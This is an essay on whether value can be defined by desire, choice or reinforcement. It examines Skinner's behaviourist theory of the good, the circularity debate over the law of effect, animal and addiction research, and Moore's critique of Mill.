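# Defining value by choice or reinforcement, and the objection that people sometimes desire the wrong things

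## What it means to define value by desire, choice or reinforcement

Several schools of thought in psychology, economics and philosophy define what is good for people by what people want or do. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that good things are positive reinforcers. Mainstream economics relies on a simple picture, which the philosopher Hausman describes in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). A person ranks the options and chooses the highest one that prices and availability allow, and the higher that option ranks, the better off the person is. Some philosophers define welfare by desire, in what is called the desire-fulfilment theory. In its simplest form, according to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), what is good in itself for people is getting what they want. All three are accounts of welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, and all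 three face the objection that people sometimes want the wrong things.

Suppose a woman stays up until two on most weeknights watching more episodes of a series than she meant to, and spends the next morning wishing she had stopped at eleven. Each episode makes her more likely to start another, so the episodes reinforce her watching. She also chooses them over sleep when she could have either. If value is defined by reinforcement or choice, the late episodes are good for her, or at least better than the sleep she gave up. A critic who sides with her morning judgment will conclude that the good is what she ought to desire, whatever she in fact desires. A defender of the definition will reply that her morning wish is one more desire, felt when the fun is over and the tiredness has just begun. The defender will add that nobody has an objective way to settle whether that wish should outrank the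 desire she acted on at midnight.

### Desire, preference, choice and reinforcement

A desire is a state of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A person can have this disposition without acting on it, as when someone craves a mango but has none in the house and doesn't feel like going to the shop.

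Preferences differ from desires because they are comparative. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) points out that a diner can desire two dishes at once but cannot prefer each to the other. Economists represent a ranking by giving each option a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for preferred options. The name misleads people into thinking that utility is a substance everyone wants. Hausman insists that nobody seeks or accumulates utility as economists define it, and that a person who consistently pursued pain could satisfy the axioms of utility theory as well as anyone else.

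A choice is an action, and it depends on a person's beliefs and constraints as well as their ranking of the options. A diner who prefers the fish may order soup because he wrongly thinks the fish has run out. Constraints, such as a budget or the hours in a day, limit the options. If the woman with the series works until ten every evening, her midnight choice shows how she ranks an episode against sleep at that hour, but not how she would spend a free afternoon. Hausman concludes that nobody can infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs. This is a serious objection to revealed preference, the practice of inferring someone's ranking from what they choose when they could have afforded other options.

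A reinforcer is an event that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. Food is a positive reinforcer if an animal presses a lever more when pressing brings food, and the end of a loud noise is a negative one if the animal presses more when pressing stops the noise. The definition doesn't require the animal to rank outcomes, hold opinions or enjoy the result, and some experiments with rats suggest that reinforcement can occur without enjoyment. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (2020) describes using light to stimulate neurons in the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain, when rats encountered an electrified rod. The rats kept returning to touch and even nibble the rod, despite repeated shocks. The same stimulation did not attract them to a dummy rod that gave no shock, so stimulation alone does not explain the effect. In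 *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) produced a similar attraction by stimulating only neurons that carry one type of dopamine receptor, and their rats would cross a barrier to reach the rod.

This laboratory case is too artificial to base a theory of human life on. But anyone who equates the good with the reinforcing must either count contact with the rod as good for the rat or give a principled reason for excluding the case. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) proposes that drugs can sensitise some people's dopamine systems so that they want the drug more without liking it more. If this is right, pursuit and enjoyment can also diverge without electrodes or lasers.

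Some philosophers explain desire in terms of reinforcement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use the thought of it to drive reward-based learning. This implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires, which many readers find hard to accept.

### Meaning, ground and evidence

The sentence "the good is what people choose" can express three different claims, and so can the versions that replace "what people choose" with "what people desire" or "what reinforces their behaviour". In each case, an argument against one claim may not work against the other two.

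The definition may be a claim about meaning, that the word "good" means "chosen". In that case "she chose it, but it wasn't good for her" is a contradiction, like "he is a married bachelor". A single coherent counterexample, even an imaginary one, refutes the claim. The woman at breakfast seems to supply one, since she says more or less that sentence and everybody understands her. G. E. Moore's objection to John Stuart Mill relies on a related thought. A psychologist can avoid the counterexample by stipulating that he will use "good" only for reinforcers, but he then needs a further argument before he draws any conclusion about what other people call good.

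The claim may instead be that, whatever the word "value" means, being chosen or desired is what makes a thing good for someone. One counterexample refutes this too, since if being desired is enough to make a thing good, every desired thing must be good. Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Eating it would be bad for him, but he replies that the theory implies only that getting the pie is good *in itself*. The sickness that follows frustrates many other desires, such as the desire to go hiking, and those losses count too under the theory. A critic therefore needs a case in which getting the desired thing does a person no good even ignoring the after-effects.

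The ground claim also faces an objection that needs no counterexample. People want to write a great novel because they think it is worth doing, and they don't think it is worth doing because it would satisfy their desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces this objection to Aristotle and finds that it makes the desire theory "quite implausible". If the objection is right, the theory would fail even if people desired exactly what is good for them, because it would still have the explanation backwards.

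Finally, the claim may be that what people choose is evidence of what is good for them. A single bad choice does not refute this claim, which fails only where bad choices are common or all err in the same direction. Hausman rejects any definition of welfare by preference but defends preferences as evidence of welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give two reasons why people may prefer what is not best for them. Preferences are not always self-interested, and false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the stronger view that satisfying preferences constitutes welfare, provided that the preferences are informed.

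How far can choices go as evidence on their own? Not all the way, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational people, according to the economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*. Write *u*(x | S) for how well off someone is when she takes x from the set of options S, and suppose that

*u*(apple | {apple}) > *u*(candy | {candy, apple}) > *u*(apple | {candy, apple}).

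When both are in front of her, she takes the candy, because eating an apple next to forbidden candy is the worst of the three outcomes for her. She would have been happiest with no candy in the room. An observer might learn this by letting her choose between the two menus, unless striking candy off the menu herself would make her feel like a weakling. In that case she never does it, and her choices match those of a person who simply likes candy better. To tell the two people apart, the observer needs something besides choices, such as a report of how happy she is or an assumption that the menu itself makes no difference to her. Kőszegi and Rabin think such assumptions are usually harmless, but they point out that economists always make them.

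### Good for a person and morally good

"She shouldn't want that" may mean that the thing is bad for her or that it is bad, full stop, and these objections need different replies. Giving money to a development charity may be morally good, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether it is good for the giver is a separate question. A person's preferences can concern either kind of good. Hausman describes a voter who prefers that one party win the Senate while rightly believing that the result will not affect her interests, or that the other party would serve them better. Her vote is poor evidence of what is good for her, even though she has made no mistake.

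Neither complaint determines what others may do about it. We can judge that a person's life is going badly by a standard they reject, and still think that nobody has the right to interfere.

### Five ways in which a desire can be wrong

People who call a desire wrong may have any of these faults in mind:

1. It rests on a false belief. A hiker wants to drink from a stream that she thinks is clean, and the water is full of parasites.
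2. It conflicts with the person's other choices. Asked to choose between two lotteries, a man takes the first; asked to put a price on each, he names a higher one for the second.
3. The person disowns it. A smoker craves a cigarette and wishes that he didn't. The wish is a second-order desire, a desire about his own desires.
4. Satisfying it harms the person. A runner who knows that she has a stress fracture wants to run the marathon anyway, and does herself lasting damage.
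5. It is morally bad. Someone wants to torture kittens, enjoys it, and suffers no ill effects.

These faults often occur together, but each can occur alone. Detecting them requires different kinds of information. An observer with only a record of choices can detect the fault of the man with the lotteries, whose reversal psychologists have found in many experiments. To detect the hiker's mistake, the observer must know what she believes and what is in the water. The kitten torturer's choices may be perfectly consistent, and no amount of data about them would show what is wrong with him.

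Ignorance, like false belief, can lead people to desire the wrong things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan brought up as a monk who turns down life as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either. The usual remedy for both ignorance and false belief is to count only informed desires, those a person would have with full relevant information and no errors of reasoning. But people sometimes knowingly accept harm. Heathwood quotes Robert Adams on a person who tells the truth at great cost to herself and for nobody else's benefit. Her desire is bad for her, but many people would admire her for it.

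Disowned desires cause the most trouble for a theory that adds up satisfied desires. In a case from Derek Parfit that Heathwood also discusses, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you will wake with a very strong desire for another dose, and you will get one for free. Accepting would increase the sum of your satisfied desires, yet hardly anyone would accept. Heathwood suggests that a desire theory might count only desires for things a person finds truly appealing, and leave out those that merely move the person to act. This may well rescue the theory, but it also removes much of what a behavioural scientist liked about it, because a person who takes the drug with delight and one who takes it without delight can make exactly the same movements.

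In a famous example, John Rawls imagined a gifted person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in parks and on well-trimmed lawns. If she is fully informed, consistent, content with her desire, healthy and harming no one, a critic who still thinks something has gone wrong can only say that counting grass is not worthy of desire, meaning that it ought not to be desired, whether or not anyone does desire it. Others will say that if she really is as described, this is the best life for her. The demand for a test of what ought to be desired is hardest to meet in this case, because the example rules out every ordinary kind of error.

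### Why behavioural definitions attract

Economists came to desire theories of value largely because of the problem of measurement. Pleasure and pain are inside people's heads, which makes them hard to measure and even harder to compare between people. The economist A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, believed that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he wanted something that a science could measure. He proposed using money to measure people's desires and aversions, and treating those as evidence of their states of consciousness. Heathwood recounts that later economists dropped the states of consciousness and came to treat the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. But the fact that preferences are convenient to measure doesn't show that welfare consists in satisfying them.

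A better argument appeals to respect for the person. The economist John Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy holds that the ultimate criterion for deciding what is good for an individual can only be that individual's own wants. The philosopher Peter Railton made the more careful claim that whatever is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if rational and aware. It is hard to believe that anyone benefits from things that never appeal to them at any point in their life. But Railton's qualification already allows desires to be corrected for ignorance, and the argument supports defining value by desire much more than by reinforcement. Rewards can make a habit more frequent even if the person detests it, and calling the habit good because it has become more frequent does not defer to that person.

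Behavioural definitions also appear to avoid the need for someone to judge what is good for people. The main rival theory uses a list of things, such as knowledge and friendship, that are good for people whether or not they want them, and someone has to draw up the list. Critics find this élitist. Defenders of lists admit that they rely on reflective judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on their behalf that every other theory of welfare does too. That seems right, because a record of what people choose cannot show whether choice is the proper measure of their good, so anyone who adopts that measure has made at least one value judgement that did not come from the record.

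## Skinner: good things are positive reinforcers

B. F. Skinner (1904–1990) was an American psychologist who studied how the consequences of behaviour change it, in laboratory animals and in people. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he argued that the survival of our culture depends on a technology of behaviour. He set out his theory of value in the sixth chapter, where he wrote that "Good things are positive reinforcers" (p. 103, quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 6*, 2021) and that bad things are negative reinforcers. Physicists and biologists can study a loaf of bread without asking what it is worth, but behavioural science studies its power to strengthen behaviour, so Skinner called behavioural science "a science of values".

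### From reinforcement to the good

On Skinner's definition, food is good because it reinforces the behaviour of hungry animals, and the heat of the sun is bad because escaping it reinforces moving into the shade. Rottschaefer (1982), in *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory*, explains that for Skinner, things are good for particular people because of their effects on those people, and have no physical property of goodness. A loaf of bread can be good for a hungry man but not, for the time being, for one who has just eaten lunch.

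Skinner explains in evolutionary terms why food reinforces behaviour. If some of our ancestors tended to repeat whatever had brought them food, they would have eaten more regularly than those who did not and left more descendants, who would have inherited the tendency. Sex reinforces behaviour for a similar reason. Other reinforcers, such as money and praise, acquire their power during a person's lifetime through their connection with reinforcers that already work.

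This explanation is about what promoted survival in the past. A strong taste for sugar helped people who seldom found any, and sugar still reinforces eating in people who can get it easily. What reinforces behaviour now may therefore not promote survival now, but Skinner's defenders sometimes move from claims about one to claims about the other.

According to Rottschaefer, Skinner thought the everyday view was that the good is whatever feels good, and he rejected it. He was not reporting what ordinary speakers mean by "good", so the woman who says that her late-night episodes are bad for her can make sense without refuting him. It is fairer to read him as making a claim about what makes things good. A reinforcer that does a person no good would count against that claim.

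### One "ought", translated

Skinner treats sentences with "ought" as statements about contingencies of reinforcement, the ways consequences depend on behaviour. For him, "You ought to read this novel" is a prediction that reading it will reinforce you. He takes the moral sentence "You ought to tell the truth" to mean roughly that, if other people's approval reinforces you, telling the truth will bring you reinforcement.

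Suppose an aunt says this to a nephew who has broken a neighbour's window. The translation mentions a behaviour (owning up), a consequence (the neighbour's approval) and a condition on the nephew (approval reinforces him). Anyone can check these. If the neighbour only shouts, the aunt was wrong. If the boy doesn't care what adults think of him, her sentence isn't exactly false, but it gives him no reason to own up.

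The translation works well for a lot of everyday advice, such as "You ought to take an umbrella", which seems to mean little more than that you will get wet without one. Skinner explains the moral cases by the control people have over each other. In a chapter of his book *About Behaviorism*, which the blog post *Question of control* (2012) transcribes, he says that a person follows a rule because the people who state and enforce it arrange consequences. He adds that people punished one another long before they had any rules or called any behaviour bad.

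For Skinner, a person's own good is whatever reinforces that person. His theory also covers the good of others, because people reinforce behaviour that reinforces them. A neighbour approves of honesty in boys, for example, because he benefits from it. Skinner puts the survival of the culture above both kinds of good and uses it to judge the practices of approval and punishment themselves.

In a different group, telling the truth may bring disapproval. For example, a young police officer sees a colleague beat a prisoner, and everyone at the station shuns officers who report such things. His colleagues' approval reinforces him, and he will get it by lying. On Skinner's translation, "You ought to tell the truth" is false when said to him, although many people would say that he is exactly the person who needs to hear it.

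Skinner could point to reinforcers for telling the truth, such as the gratitude of the prisoner's family or the relief of not having to keep a story straight. In many real cases these might outweigh the reinforcers for lying, but we can stipulate that lying brings this officer more reinforcement over his whole life. Skinner could also argue that a police force that rewards perjury weakens the culture it belongs to, but this doesn't help if the culture's survival doesn't reinforce the officer's behaviour.

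### Feelings and the sadist

Skinner is easily misread as a hedonist, someone who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself. Rottschaefer finds versions of this mistake in three papers from the 1970s. Gilbert Fulmer wrote that values, for Skinner, are "nothing more than the way people feel about facts". George Graham and Max Hocutt, who later defended Skinner's theory, implicitly equated positive reinforcers with good feelings.

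Skinner accepts that eating may produce pleasure, and that pleasure may be a clue that something is reinforcing, but he denies that the feeling causes the behaviour or gives the food its value. He treats wanting similarly, saying that a person wants something if he acts to get it when the occasion arises. Someone who wants to eat may feel hunger pangs, but Skinner insists that wanting is not a feeling and that no feeling is why the person acts.

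All three critics discussed the sadist, and Fulmer's example was the Roman emperor Caligula. If Caligula tortures people more often because his prisoners scream, then on Skinner's account the screams are a positive reinforcer and therefore good for him, whether or not he enjoys them.

Skinner could accept this and add that the torture is bad for the prisoners, and that other people will punish Caligula if they can. This describes the conflict realistically, but it does not imply that Caligula is making a mistake. If he is powerful enough to escape punishment, "Caligula ought to stop" is false on Skinner's translation. This may be tolerable in a theory of Caligula's own welfare, since a simple desire theory also implies that a successful torturer gets something good, but Skinner's theory was supposed to cover the rest of value as well.

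Rottschaefer answers differently, arguing that a science of behaviour looks for reinforcers that are general to the species and that the critics went wrong by considering only those of individuals and societies. What is humanly valuable would then not depend on one emperor's tastes. He says that this gives Skinner the resources to refute the relativist, but he doesn't work out the refutation, and it is hard to see how it would go. Playing the oboe reinforces very few people, but nobody concludes that oboists have gone wrong. Skinner himself also suggests that people who have suffered harm may be genetically disposed to find signs of damage reinforcing. He thinks that this tendency should have had evolutionary advantages, though he is cautious about how much human aggression is innate. If this suggestion is right, another person's injury is sometimes a reinforcer for the species in general,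 so generality cannot distinguish injury from food.

### Counterfeit notes and happy slaves

Skinner does recognise that reinforcers can mislead people. Money reinforces behaviour because people can exchange it for other things, but a counterfeit note or a bad cheque can reinforce behaviour even when no exchange is possible. This is the nearest thing in his system to a desire based on a false belief. Skinner extends the point to flattery and to the simulated affection that some experts urge on parents and teachers. It also applies to a machine that learns to win its users' approval.

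Genuine reinforcers can also cause harm later. Skinner writes that governments may use gambling, sport and alcohol to keep people from leaving. A state lottery can raise the same money as a tax without provoking resistance, because it pays out after an unpredictable number of tickets. He observes that the amount of reinforcement is not proportional to its effect on behaviour, which fits the finding that pigeons on some schedules pass up the larger payoff.

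Skinner can explain why the woman watches her series until two. Each episode reinforces her watching at once, while the tiredness arrives hours later, too late to discourage it. Because the tiredness is aversive, it counts against the episodes by his own standard. But to conclude that she is worse off overall, he would have to weigh the episodes against the bad morning. He cannot base that judgement on her behaviour, which already favours the episodes.

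Skinner himself raises a harder case. Discussing the saying that it is better to be a conscious slave than a happy one, he agrees that the real threat is a system of slavery so well designed that nobody revolts. The ultimate consequences for the slave, he says, are exploitative and hence aversive. But he defines aversive things as those that organisms turn away from, and the happy slave doesn't turn away from his slavery. Skinner could reply that the slave would turn away if the consequences came sooner, which may well be true of a slave whose health fails at forty. But if the slave lives to a contented old age on his master's rewards, Skinner needs some standard other than the slave's reinforcers to explain what has gone wrong.

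### Is a reinforcer just whatever reinforces?

Some psychologists thought the trouble began with the idea of a reinforcer itself. Edward Thorndike's law of effect is roughly that animals come to repeat responses that have satisfying results. He defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain. Leo Postman pointed out that a critic could reduce the law to the claim that the animal does what it does because it does it. A similar complaint applies to Skinner. If a rat presses a lever because food reinforces pressing, and "food reinforces pressing" means only that the rat presses more when food follows, the explanation looks empty.

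The psychologist Paul Meehl answered the charge of circularity in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950). He first distinguished circular definitions, which use the term they define, from circular proofs, which assume their conclusion. He argued that the definition of a reinforcer is not circular, because people can understand "stimulus", "response" and "increase" without having heard of reinforcement. He also knew of no responsible theorist who had tried to prove the law by assuming it.

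Meehl imagines a Martian who has never felt a need watching a rat in a T-shaped maze, to show where the factual content lies. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after more runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian notes that when the rat turns right, it twists its body to the right, comes closer to a green wall, ends up in a box with knots in the wood, moves nearer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus, and finds a cup of sunflower seeds. He varies these one at a time, and only the seeds make much difference. He then finds that seeds also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and marble-rolling in rats that have not eaten recently.

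Meehl calls a reinforcer *trans-situational* if it strengthens any response the animal can learn. His Weak Law of Effect is that all reinforcers are trans-situational. This could be false, because a stimulus might strengthen right turns in rats but not lever-pressing. Meehl allows for some exceptions. For example, it would probably be almost impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and leave it in a box, since the cat would eat the liver first. His Strong Law, which he calls a "rash inductive leap", adds that learning never strengthens a response without a trans-situational reinforcer.

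Once psychologists know from other experiments that seeds reinforce rats' behaviour, they can use the seeds to explain why a rat has learned something new. Meehl compares this with explaining why a door keeps closing by mentioning the spring on the other side. The explanation isn't deep, but it could have been false.

Skinner had dismissed the charge of circularity by noting that experimenters find some stimuli produce the change and others do not, and classify them accordingly. He was right about the logic and did not need Meehl's law. An experiment could refute the claim that sunflower seeds strengthen right turns, even if they strengthened nothing else. The claim is therefore not circular, though psychologists can predict much more if reinforcers also work across situations.

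In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, David Premack (1959) proposed a way to predict, before any training, which of two activities will reinforce the other. The experimenter measures how often an animal does each activity when it is free to do so. The more frequent activity should then reinforce the less frequent one, and never the reverse. Premack tried this on a Cebus monkey that could push a door, press a lever or reach into an empty bin. In 90-minute sessions with one device at a time, the monkey pushed the door about 100 times, pressed the lever about 50 times and reached into the bin about 20 times.

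Premack then locked the door after each push, so that the monkey had to press the lever to open it again. Lever presses rose to about 120 a session. When he reversed the arrangement, so that pushing the door unlocked the lever, the monkey pushed the door only about 80 times, no more than before. After he removed the door, the monkey kept pressing the lever at a raised rate for two sessions, then fell below its original rate over the next two.

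One monkey is weak evidence, but Premack also tested a first-grade class of 33 children. For 15 minutes they could freely play a pinball machine and take chocolates from a dispenser, and 61% of them played more often than they ate. A few days later, half of these players had to eat a chocolate before each turn at pinball. They ate on average 25.5 more chocolates than in the first session, compared with 5 more among the players who could still play without eating. One child who ate 81 more raised the average, but the medians, 19 and 4, also differed widely. Among the children who had preferred eating, those who had to play for their chocolates played 9.4 more turns on average, compared with 2 more for those who did not. The experimenter prompted children who were slow to start, which may have contributed to these increases. Still, pinball reinforced eating in some children, and chocolate reinforced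 pinball in others.

### What the law of effect does for value

Meehl's Martian learns that sunflower seeds strengthen almost anything a hungry rat can learn, but this shows that the seeds are good for the rat only if he has already decided to call whatever has this effect good. More maze experiments would not test that decision. In a review on chomsky.info (1971), the linguist Noam Chomsky insists on distinguishing Skinner's speculations about human behaviour from his experiments on conditioning. The distinction matters here because the experiments can be sound without supporting the definition of value.

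Meehl's law helps Skinner a little. If each reinforcer strengthened only one response, seeds would be good for a rat that got them by turning right and worthless to the same rat when it pressed a lever. Because reinforcers carry over, Skinner can say simply that food is good for hungry rats. But Premack's results partly undermine this. Pressing the lever should reinforce the monkey's reaching into the bin but cannot reinforce its pushing the door, so we can't say whether lever-pressing is a reinforcer without specifying which behaviour it is supposed to strengthen. If good things are reinforcers, we can't say whether lever-pressing is good for the monkey either. Skinner could say at most that one activity is better than another for this monkey at this time, which brings his theory close to a ranking of preferences.

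How often people do something is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Most people check the time far more often than they visit their parents, but would sooner give up their clocks than the visits. This is a problem for anyone who wants to turn Premack's ranking into a theory of value, though not for Premack, who was explaining reinforcement.

A defender might compare Skinner's definition to the claim that water is H₂O, which nobody could have discovered by asking people what "water" means. Chemists accepted that claim because it explained nearly everything people already knew about water. Skinner's definition also explains a fair amount, including why people call food and warmth good and why they praise honesty in their neighbours. It does much worse with "I keep doing this, and it's ruining my life", where the repetition is part of the speaker's complaint.

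### Reinforcement without enjoyment

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that switched on a brief electric current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, but soon stopped when the experimenters disconnected the current. Pressing brought no food, water or mate, so the current itself was the reinforcer, and it was very powerful.

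Olds and Milner had measured only lever pressing, though people soon began to talk about pleasure centres in the brain. To find out whether an animal enjoys something, researchers need a separate sign of enjoyment. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson used facial reactions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In work published in 1998, Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they still licked their lips at sugar as normal rats do.

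The rats that kept returning to an electrified rod show the reverse, pursuit with no visible benefit. In their 2024 review, Robinson and Berridge still maintain that dopamine drives wanting and not liking. They also discuss patients with Parkinson's disease who develop addiction-like habits while taking drugs that act on dopamine. They use the distinction between wanting and liking to explain human addiction, but some rival theories emphasise habit or the relief of withdrawal. The evidence that pursuit and enjoyment can separate in rats is stronger than the evidence that this separation explains addiction.

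None of this refutes Skinner's account of reinforcement, since he never claimed that reinforcers must feel good. A behaviourist could add that lip-licking is just more behaviour. But the experiments do undermine the impression that a reinforcer must benefit the animal. When we agree that food is good for a hungry rat, we are probably thinking of the rat's pleasure or health. A current that makes the rat press frantically is just as good on Skinner's definition, though it may give the rat neither.

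Rottschaefer reads Skinner in a way that would exclude the current. On his reading, the reinforcing effect of food is a state in which the body functions well, or one that contributes to this and ultimately to survival. A rat that neglects its food to press a lever is not functioning well, so the current isn't really good for it. This verdict is sensible, and the same reasoning would exclude many drugs. But the standard is now healthy functioning, which an experimenter can't establish by counting lever presses. Someone would have to define functioning well, and the experimenter would then have to examine the rat's health.

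### Why care whether the culture survives?

Skinner also needs a standard beyond people's present reinforcers because he wants to change what reinforces them. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Skinner's Quote of the Day* includes his remark that the problem is to design a world that its future inhabitants will like, rather than one that people as they are now would like. A designer who can shape the inhabitants' likings could get them to like many different worlds, including one full of happy slaves. Skinner chooses between these worlds by asking which culture will survive. He compares a culture to a species in a passage reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2021), saying that its environment selects it and that it survives if it is good at meeting its members' needs and keeping them out of danger.

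Skinner himself raises the obvious objection that he gives nobody a reason to care. He imagines someone asking why they should be concerned about the survival of a particular kind of economic system. His answer, quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 7* (2021), is that there is "no good reason" to be concerned. He adds that if a culture has failed to persuade its members otherwise, "so much the worse" for it.

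Skinner's answer fits his translation of "ought". If nothing reinforces my efforts to preserve my culture, "You ought to preserve it" is false of me, and Skinner admits this. But in his terms "so much the worse" can only mean that the culture is less likely to last, and a person who asks why that matters already knows it. Skinner might add that cultures whose members don't care tend to die out, so most surviving cultures have members who do. That would explain why the concern is common, but it would not give anyone a reason to share it.

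It is also unclear how a designer would apply the standard. Staddon observes in *Values* that every successful society relies on values that may be essential to its success, but that we usually cannot predict which values those are. Even a correct prediction might be unwelcome, since a culture can last a long time while treating many of its members badly. Rottschaefer replies that Skinner means more by survival than bare persistence, and points to the goals Skinner sets for a designer of cultures, including civil order, medical care, a healthy environment and openness to change. Most readers will approve of these goals, but ancient Egypt lasted for some three thousand years with rudimentary medicine and little interest in change. A designer who insists on good medical care and openness to change must therefore want them for some reason besides survival.

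## Mill and Moore: from what is desired to what ought to be desired

More than a century before Skinner wrote about value, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill also argued from what people pursue to what is good. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he held that we should judge all conduct by how much happiness it promotes, and by happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. He based this standard on the claim that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, meaning for its own sake. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked Mill's argument for that claim in *Principia Ethica* (1903). His attack is a classic source for the objection that people may not desire what they ought to desire.

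### Mill's argument in steps

Mill admits at the start of his fourth chapter that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary sense of "prove". A doctor can show that a treatment is good by showing that it leads to health, but if someone asks why health is good, there may be nothing further to point to. Mill therefore offers considerations that he hopes will persuade:

1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it.
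2. In the same way, the only evidence that something is desirable "is that people do actually desire it".
3. Each person desires his own happiness, so far as he believes he can attain it.
4. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
5. So the general happiness is a good to all persons taken together.
6. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and the parts of happiness.
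7. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and promoting it is the test of all conduct.

Many critics have accused Mill of inferring, in step 5, that everyone desires the general happiness because each person desires his own. *Mill's Utilitarianism* (1985), an introductory essay credited to F. E. L. Priestley, quotes a letter in which Mill explained that he meant instead that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then their sum must be a good. This argument is better but has a gap, because step 4 concerns what is good *to* each person. A woman's happiness may be good to her and worthless to a rival who hates her, so it is unclear in what sense the happiness of both is a good to the pair.

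Step 6 seems false because people also want money, fame and virtue for their own sake, as Mill agrees. He says money at first has no more appeal than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people want it for what it buys. After years of connecting money with those things, a miser wants to have it more than he wants to spend it, and Mill concludes that money has become part of the miser's happiness. Skinner later gave a similar account of how money becomes a reinforcer. Moore thought Mill's conclusion was nonsense, because if happiness is pleasure, the coins themselves would have to be part of the miser's pleasant feelings.

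Moore also denied that people desire only pleasure. When he wants a glass of port, the thought of drinking it pleases him, and this pleasure helps cause his desire, but the desire is for the port. If he wanted nothing except pleasure, his desire might just as well lead him to drink wormwood.

Mill distinguishes desire from will, so he does not treat everything people do as a sign of what they desire. He observes that people often keep doing something out of habit after they have stopped wanting it for itself, and that some follow harmful habits against their own deliberate preference. The result of habit, he writes, "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". Mill could therefore agree that each late episode makes the woman more likely to watch another, but deny that this is evidence that the episodes are good for her. An observer who only counts episodes cannot tell whether she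 is acting from desire or from habit.

### Moore's reply

Moore argued that the comparison with "visible" fails. "Visible" means able to be seen, so anything people see is visible. "Desirable" means "what ought to be desired or deserves to be desired", just as a detestable person is one who deserves to be detested. A man who wants to drive home drunk proves that people can desire this, but not that anybody ought to desire it.

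Mill therefore needs "desirable" to have two senses at once. If it means "able to be desired", step 2 is fairly safe, but step 7 means only that happiness is the one thing people can want for its own sake, which gives no guidance. Step 7 does give guidance if "desirable" means "worthy of desire", but then the comparison with seeing and hearing doesn't support step 2.

Moore also accuses Mill of contradicting himself. Mill writes of better and nobler objects of desire, so he must think that people sometimes desire worse ones. He also warns readers not to confuse the rule of action with people's motives, which he thinks usually differ from it. Moore points out that if the good were whatever people desire, it would automatically be their motive, so the rule and the motive could not differ. "We ought to desire happiness because we do desire it" would then mean only "We desire happiness because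 we desire it".

These further criticisms assume that Mill defined "good" as "desired". Moore read him that way, and accused him of what he called the naturalistic fallacy. In the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he explains this as mistaking some other property of good things for goodness itself. All yellow things may send out a certain kind of light, but we knew what yellow was long before anyone discovered the light. Similarly, everything good might turn out to be pleasant, or desired, without "good" meaning either.

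Later philosophers often used Moore's phrase "naturalistic fallacy" for any attempt to derive values from facts. Kovesi (1984) argues in *Principia Ethica Re-examined* that this misreads Moore, who thought the same mistake could occur where no values were involved, for example if someone defined pleasure as the sensation of red. The mistake is to treat two different things as one, so Moore cannot show that anyone has made it until he has shown that goodness and the property used to define it are different.

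### Desire as evidence

Priestley argues that Mill did not define "good" as "desired". Mill claims that seeing a thing proves that it is visible, not that "visible" means "seen", and his claim about desire is likewise about evidence. On this reading, Mill treats desires as evidence, much as Hausman treats preferences, except that Mill thinks there is no other evidence.

The charge of tautology then fails, but Moore's other objection doesn't depend on any definition. He objects that desiring a thing doesn't prove that anyone ought to desire it, whereas seeing a thing does prove that it is visible. Priestley answers that Mill never thought desire proved this. In his essay "Nature", Mill argued at length that what is natural is no guide to what ought to be, and he thought that people should stamp out many of their natural propensities.

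Priestley considers a weaker argument that Mill could have used. People ought to desire a thing for its own sake only if they can, and the only evidence that they can is that some of them do. So there can be evidence that people ought to desire something for its own sake only if some people already do. This argument is compatible with bad desires, but it can only rule things out. Even if people desire nothing but happiness for its own sake, it follows only that there is no evidence that they ought to desire anything else that way. Mill would still have to show that anything at all is worthy of desire.

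On the reading that Priestley finally prefers, Mill accepts a desire as evidence of what is desirable only if it is for something wanted for its own sake and comes from experience. My desire to live by the sea counts if I have it because I lived there and was glad of it, but not if I have it because I saw a brochure. The gladness is then the primary evidence, and the desire matters because it results from the gladness.

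On this version, some desires count as mistaken, such as those of the orphan monk, who has no experience of other lives. But there is nothing wrong with Caligula's pleasure in screams, considered by itself, if he has tried other pleasures and is gladder of this one. Mill would still condemn the torture because it harms the prisoners.

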